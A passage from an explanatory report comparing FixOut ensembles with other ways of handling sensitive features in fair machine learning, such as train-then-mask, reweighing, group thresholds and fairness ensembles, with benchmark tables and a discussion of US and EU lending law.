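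Ko and colleagues mostly compared classes chosen because a network did badly on them, which are also the classes where networks disagree most. A single network's poor result on its ten worst classes is probably partly bad luck, which would exaggerate the improvement from averaging. Schweighofer and colleagues compared people by age, gender and race, where networks don't necessarily disagree more about the worse-off group. They also measured gaps between groups in positive predictions and error rates, whereas Ko and colleagues measured accuracy, which can rise in both groups while such gaps widen.

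*Fairness of Deep Ensembles* (Claucich, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy by sex or gender, and its results mostly agreed with those of Ko and colleagues. In artificial data with 20 per cent men and many wrong labels for women, an ensemble of 20 networks raised accuracy from 75.3 to 78.3 per cent and cut the gap between the sexes from 1.9 points to almost zero. On celebrity photographs, accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men, the group with the harder task, and by 0.7 points for women.

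Claucich and colleagues conclude that ensembles robustly narrow gaps, but their X-ray results are more mixed. Performance for women improved so much that it overtook performance for men. The gap was smallest with three networks, then grew in women's favour as more were added. The team had also varied the proportions of men and women in the training data and chosen mixes that gave good results, so these ensembles had a more favourable start than most would.

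Making the members fair before combining them seems to work better than relying on chance disagreement. Rystrøm and colleagues did this with 21 members on three sets of medical images. They scored each method by averaging the best accuracy it reached at a series of minimum true positive rates from 50 to 100 per cent. On photographs of skin conditions, with only 60 positive cases in the smallest group, their method scored 67.7 per cent, an ordinary ensemble 57.0 and a single network 51.3. But on the same photographs, a single network with the same kind of fairness constraint had a smaller fairness violation than their method, 0.048 against 0.057, though it was less accurate.

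### Disagreement between feature-ablated members

Feature-ablated members disagree partly because their inputs differ, and they are unlikely to disagree equally across groups. On Adult, for example, a member without marital status will differ most from the others for people whose scores depend strongly on marital status. If most of those people belong to one group, averaging will change that group's results more than the other's. A developer could check this by calculating the spread of the members' scores separately for each group in a test set, but the Lorraine group published no such figures.

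FixOut's weights are not designed to correct for this, since they depend on contributions, not gaps. Choosing weights by their effect on gaps may also be hard. Schweighofer and colleagues tried both choosing the best weights on validation data and setting weights according to each network's fairness violation. On average, both methods produced ensembles whose accuracy and disparity fell between those of single networks and the plain average, but the results varied widely between runs.

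A small experiment on the Adult dataset comes closest to testing whether an ensemble's members need different inputs. Ko and colleagues removed race and sex and trained neural networks on the other 12 features, so the networks differed only by chance. Averaging them improved predictions by 2.53 per cent for American Indian and Eskimo people who earned more than $50,000. This is one result for a very small group, and the networks still had marital status and relationship as inputs. But it suggests that an ensemble can help a disadvantaged group even when no member takes race or sex as an input.

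## How does the method compare with other ways of handling sensitive features?

Developers have several alternatives to a FixOut ensemble. The options differ in what they are meant to reduce, whether the finished system needs data on each person's sex or race, and why they lose accuracy.

| Method | What it tries to reduce | Uses the person's sensitive features when deciding? | Why accuracy can fall |
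|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the features | Direct use | No | The model loses information, though proxies supply some of it |
| FixOut ensemble | Reliance on the features | Yes, if it flags two or more | Each member loses some information |
| Training with the features, then neutralising them | Direct use and the extra weight on proxies | No | The model loses information that proxies cannot replace |
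| Reweighing the data | Demographic parity gap | Not if the model omits them | The model fits an altered population |
| Constraints during training | A chosen gap | Usually not | The model gives up accuracy for a smaller gap |
| Group-specific thresholds | A chosen gap | Yes | The thresholds may not be the most accurate ones |

### Train then mask

Deleting a feature before training shifts some of its effect onto its proxies (the omitted-variable bias described earlier). Ghili and colleagues avoid this by deleting the feature after training. Their method, "train then mask", has three steps:

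1. Train a model on all the features, including the sensitive one.
2. When making predictions, give everyone the same value for the sensitive feature, for example by treating everyone as female.
3. Add a constant to every score, chosen to give the highest accuracy on a separate validation set.

The model learns the weights of the other features with sex included as an input, so it doesn't need to use those features as substitutes for sex. It then makes its decisions without that input.

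The researchers' definition of fairness requires that people who differ only in the sensitive feature get the same prediction, and that the method never reverse the original model's ranking of two people in the same group. They prove that train then mask meets both conditions if the original model first combines the other features into a single score, and a higher score always raises the prediction, whatever the person's group. A linear model works this way. A model that gives more weight to years of employment for men than for women may fail the second condition, because treating every man as a woman could change which men rank highest.

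These are the results of their experiments, with accuracy in per cent and the demographic parity gap in percentage points:

| | Accuracy: all features | Deleted | Masked | Gap: all features | Deleted | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, linear model | 82.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 17.0 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 82.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| German credit, linear model | 75 | 73 | 74 | 26 | 23 | 19 |
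| German credit, neural network | 72 | 69 | 73 | 23 | 17 | 16 |
| COMPAS, linear model | 76.8 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 35 | 22 | 20 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 76.7 | 74.1 | 74.0 | 35 | 25 | 22 |

Masking left a smaller gap than deletion in all six cases, at about the same accuracy. The improvement was largest on Adult, where deletion had hardly helped. With the neural network on Adult, however, the gap narrowed because fewer men got the favourable prediction. Their share fell from 25.9 per cent after deletion to 19.2 per cent after masking, while the share of women went from 9.2 to 9.1 per cent.

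The method also works with several sensitive features. Treating everyone in Adult as a black woman left a gap of 8.3 points between the sexes, compared with 17.0 after deleting both sex and race. Accuracy was 82.4 per cent.

### Averaging over a feature's values

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed an earlier method for neutralising a feature. It also starts by training on everything, but then replaces each person's sensitive value with the population average. In a linear model, this gives the same result as predicting once for each possible value and averaging the predictions. For other models, the averaging version is

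$$\bar f(x)=\sum_s p(s)\,f(x,s)$$

Here *x* stands for the person's other features, *s* is a value of the sensitive feature, and *p*(*s*) is the share of the whole population with that value.

A model trained without the feature does something similar with different weights. Given enough data and flexibility, it learns

$$\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,f(x,s)$$

The weights are now the shares among people with the same *x*. If *x* includes "husband", almost all the weight goes to the prediction for a man. This is how a proxy brings back a deleted feature. Using the population's shares for everyone prevents it.

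Suppose a model gives an applicant a probability of 0.46 as a woman and would give her 0.54 as a man. Women make up a third of the population but 90 per cent of people who share her other features. Averaging the two probabilities using the population's shares of women and men gives (0.46 + 2 × 0.54)/3 = 0.51, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 accepts her. A model trained without sex as a feature gives 0.9 × 0.46 + 0.1 × 0.54 = 0.47, so the lender refuses her. An ensemble that averages the models with and without sex gives a probability between 0.46 and 0.47, so the lender refuses her then too.

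### One model with many values, or many models?

FixOut averages the predictions of models that lack different features, and most of those models still use the applicant's real sex or race. Pope and Sydnor's method instead averages one model's predictions over every value the sensitive feature could take, so the applicant's own value has no effect.

The earlier worked example shows how this affects proxies. The true score was *x* − 2*a*, where *a* marks membership of the disadvantaged group, and the original model had a gap of 3. The table also gives the mean squared error, measured against outcomes that include the penalty on group 1.

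| Method | Score | Gap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | *x* − 2*a* | 3 | 0 |
| Average of models with and without *a* | 1.2*x* − *a* − 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Deleting *a* | 1.4*x* − 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Averaging over the values of *a* | *x* − 1 | 1 | 1 |

Train then mask with a constant of −1 gives the same score as the last row. The ensemble makes smaller errors than the methods below it because it keeps part of the penalty. If the penalty is discrimination, much of this extra accuracy comes from reproducing that discrimination.

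Neutralising a feature can also backfire. In the earlier example where membership raised group 1's scores, deleting *a* widened the gap from 0.5 to 0.9. Neutralising *a* widens it to 1, because the proxy can no longer make up for any of the lost advantage. This could harm groups like the women who were overcharged for loans in Coots and colleagues' audit.

Neutralising also creates artificial records. In the Adult data, treating everyone as female produces thousands of records of women listed as husbands. A linear model can still make a sensible prediction for such a record, but a random forest's training data may contain none like it, so the forest's prediction could be close to arbitrary. FixOut's members avoid this problem because they only use real values.

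Pope and Sydnor report that their method removes proxy effects and is more accurate than an outright ban on contentious variables such as zip codes and credit scores. In the worked example, however, it is slightly less accurate than deleting only the sensitive feature.

Neither method of neutralising corrects other inputs that discrimination has distorted. *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) gives the example of American states that required voters to be literate while restricting minorities' access to education. The paper therefore treats such an input as an outcome in its own right and corrects it before using it to predict anything else.

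Bhargava and colleagues concede that LimeOut is of little use when only one sensitive feature reaches the top ten, and they suggest removing that feature. The developer could instead mask it in the original model, without retraining.

### Changing the data, the training or the threshold

Reweighing makes some training examples count for more than others, so that group and outcome are no longer related. Each combination of group and outcome gets the weight

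$$\frac{P(\text{group})\times P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group and outcome})}$$

In the opening example of 200 borrowers, 60 of the 100 people in group A repaid, as did 40 of the 100 in group B. If repayment were unrelated to group, 50 in each would have repaid. Borrowers who repaid therefore get a weight of 50/60 = 0.83 in group A and 50/40 = 1.25 in group B, while defaulters get 1.25 in group A and 0.83 in group B. The lender needs to know the groups to calculate the weights, but the trained model doesn't have to use them.

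Constraints during training change the model instead of the data. *FAIR-CARE* (Criscuolo, Salnitri and Martinenghi, 2026) describes several kinds. In adversarial debiasing, a second neural network is trained to infer each person's group from the first network's predictions, while the first is trained to make this difficult. Another technique turns a fairness constraint into a series of ordinary training tasks and produces a classifier that makes some decisions at random.

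Group-specific thresholds do not change the trained model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows how to build a classifier that meets the paper's fairness criterion from any existing predictor. The lender in the opening example, which approves 80 per cent of good borrowers in group A and 70 per cent in group B, could lower group B's threshold until it approves 80 per cent of good borrowers in both. If no single threshold gives exactly the right rate, the method chooses at random between two. The method requires knowing every applicant's group.

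Such thresholds suit deep ensembles. Schweighofer and colleagues found that averaging made the networks' probabilities match actual outcomes more closely, so the threshold mattered more. For a single network, any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy, while an ensemble had a clear best value for each group. When predicting age from face photographs, the researchers could reduce an ensemble's gap between the sexes to that of an average single network without losing accuracy. When they aimed for a gap of 0.05, the single networks lost accuracy but the ensemble did not. The Lorraine group did not try this with a FixOut ensemble, though a developer could.

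Methods that target equal approval rates can make some kinds of discrimination worse. Ghili and colleagues imagine a college that admits three of four applicants from one group and two of four from another. The first group has higher test scores, but the college discriminates against it by refusing one of its members while admitting an otherwise identical applicant from the second group. Equalising the admission rates would hurt the first group further. Train then mask would help it by removing the penalty for group membership without equalising admission rates.

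### Ensembles that aim at fairness

Unlike FixOut, which has no fairness target, some ensembles are designed to reduce gaps between groups directly. MAAT trains one model for accuracy and another for fairness, then combines their predictions. MirrorFair copies the training data with the sensitive values flipped, trains a model on each version and adjusts how it combines the two models to make decisions fairer.

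### Comparative tests from 2025 and 2026

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on the Adult, COMPAS and Taiwanese credit data, averaging the results over four kinds of classifier and three random splits. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the methods, along with the demographic parity (DP) and equal opportunity (EO) gaps between the sexes in percentage points.

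| | Adult: accuracy | DP | EO | COMPAS: accuracy | DP | EO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.9 | 18.1 | 9.6 | 64.6 | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5 | 13.3 | 2.8 | 65.1 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.1 | 4.8 | 21.8 | 65.0 | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| MAAT | 84.4 | 10.2 | 6.0 | 65.1 | 14.9 | 9.0 |
| MirrorFair | 84.7 | 13.0 | 4.3 | 64.8 | 14.5 | 9.0 |
| Equalised odds adjustment | 82.6 | 10.5 | 3.7 | 60.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
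| Reject option | 77.6 | 3.6 | 15.7 | 64.7 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Correlation tuning adjusts the training data to weaken the link between the sensitive feature and the outcome. The equalised odds adjustment changes some predictions after the model has made them, to bring the groups' error rates closer together. The reject option changes only uncertain predictions, in favour of the disadvantaged group.

No method was best on everything. Adversarial debiasing nearly closed the demographic parity gap on Adult but more than doubled the equal opportunity gap, and it widened both gaps on COMPAS. The two fairness ensembles narrowed both gaps on both datasets and lost at most half a point of accuracy. On the Taiwanese data, the original gap between the sexes was only 2.1 points, so there was little for any method to improve.

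Li and colleagues also used large language models to make the predictions, giving them a few examples chosen to encourage fairness. The conventional methods were fairer and more accurate on average. This was still true on the Adult dataset with GPT-5 and three other models, though all four are now well behind the best available.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, looked at who gains and who loses. They tested eight methods on five datasets, with 20 runs for each of 44 tasks. These are the average percentages of each group given the favourable prediction, for the 32 tasks with a single sensitive feature:

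| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.9 | 34.8 |
| Reweighing | 44.6 | 38.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 46.2 | 35.4 |
| Equalised odds adjustment | 46.5 | 39.2 |
| MAAT | 46.4 | 37.9 |

MirrorFair's gains for the disadvantaged group came with losses for the other group. When Chen and colleagues then applied it only to the disadvantaged group, that group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The Lorraine researchers reported gaps but not each group's rates, so their results don't show whether FixOut narrowed a gap by helping one group or by harming the other.

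Accuracy fell more in health care. Criscuolo and colleagues compared 12 techniques on seven medical datasets, using six kinds of classifier and 11 fairness measures. The techniques that did best on fairness lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, and most differences between techniques were not statistically significant. On one dataset, the original models already met nearly all the fairness criteria, so the researchers advise checking the original models' fairness before applying any technique.

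Two other studies also found that simple measures can work but that results depend on the data. *Fairness on a Budget, Across the Board* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary practices such as rescaling features and balancing the data in 5,940 experiments, and found that none helped everywhere. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that a well-tuned ordinary image model could match or beat specialised fairness methods.

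None of these comparisons includes LimeOut or FixOut, so there is no basis for ranking the method against the others. Comparing results from separate studies would not help, because their original models differ too much in accuracy. On Adult, Alves's original logistic regression was 67.1 per cent accurate, while the original models in Li and colleagues' study averaged 84.9 per cent. Differences in preparation and training that produce such a large gap would hide any difference between the fairness methods. A fair test would run FixOut, MAAT, MirrorFair, train then mask and plain deletion on the same splits with the same classifiers.

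### Can a lender use members that know sex or race?

With two or more flagged features, every member except the fully ablated one still uses at least one of them. In the United States, this rules the ensemble out for most lending. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, with narrow exceptions. The ban applies however little a feature is used, so giving a member a small weight does not make its use of race lawful. The lender could keep only the fully ablated member, but that is the same as deleting the features. Group-specific thresholds and Chen and colleagues' one-sided version of MirrorFair have the same legal problem.

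The rule does let lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, if age does not count against elderly applicants. Lenders may also consider whether an applicant's home has a telephone, but not whether the telephone is listed in the applicant's name, which is roughly what the telephone column in the German data records.

Train then mask keeps sex and race out of the decision but requires them to build the model. American lenders usually cannot collect this information outside mortgage lending, and the words "any aspect" leave room to dispute whether they could use it in training. In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz suggest changing the law to require lenders either to collect such data or to use models that isolate the predictive power of acceptable variables. Neutralising a sensitive feature is one way to build such a model.

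As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, process especially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the protected data once they have corrected the bias. This permission suits testing an ensemble for racial disparity or training a model that later masks race, but it poorly suits a FixOut member that uses race, because the lender would need every new applicant's race for as long as it used that member.

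The EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Commission had proposed extending the permission to more kinds of AI system and to organisations that use them, but still only for detecting and correcting bias. Developers can find the exact conditions in the amended text.

The permission covers data such as ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex, age or marital status, which EU data protection law does not put in the same category. A developer can process those three features without the permission, but discrimination law still applies to the decisions. Ghili and colleagues note that EU law bars direct or indirect use of protected attributes in several kinds of decision, so a lender would need to check that each ensemble member's inputs are lawful for the lender's particular product.
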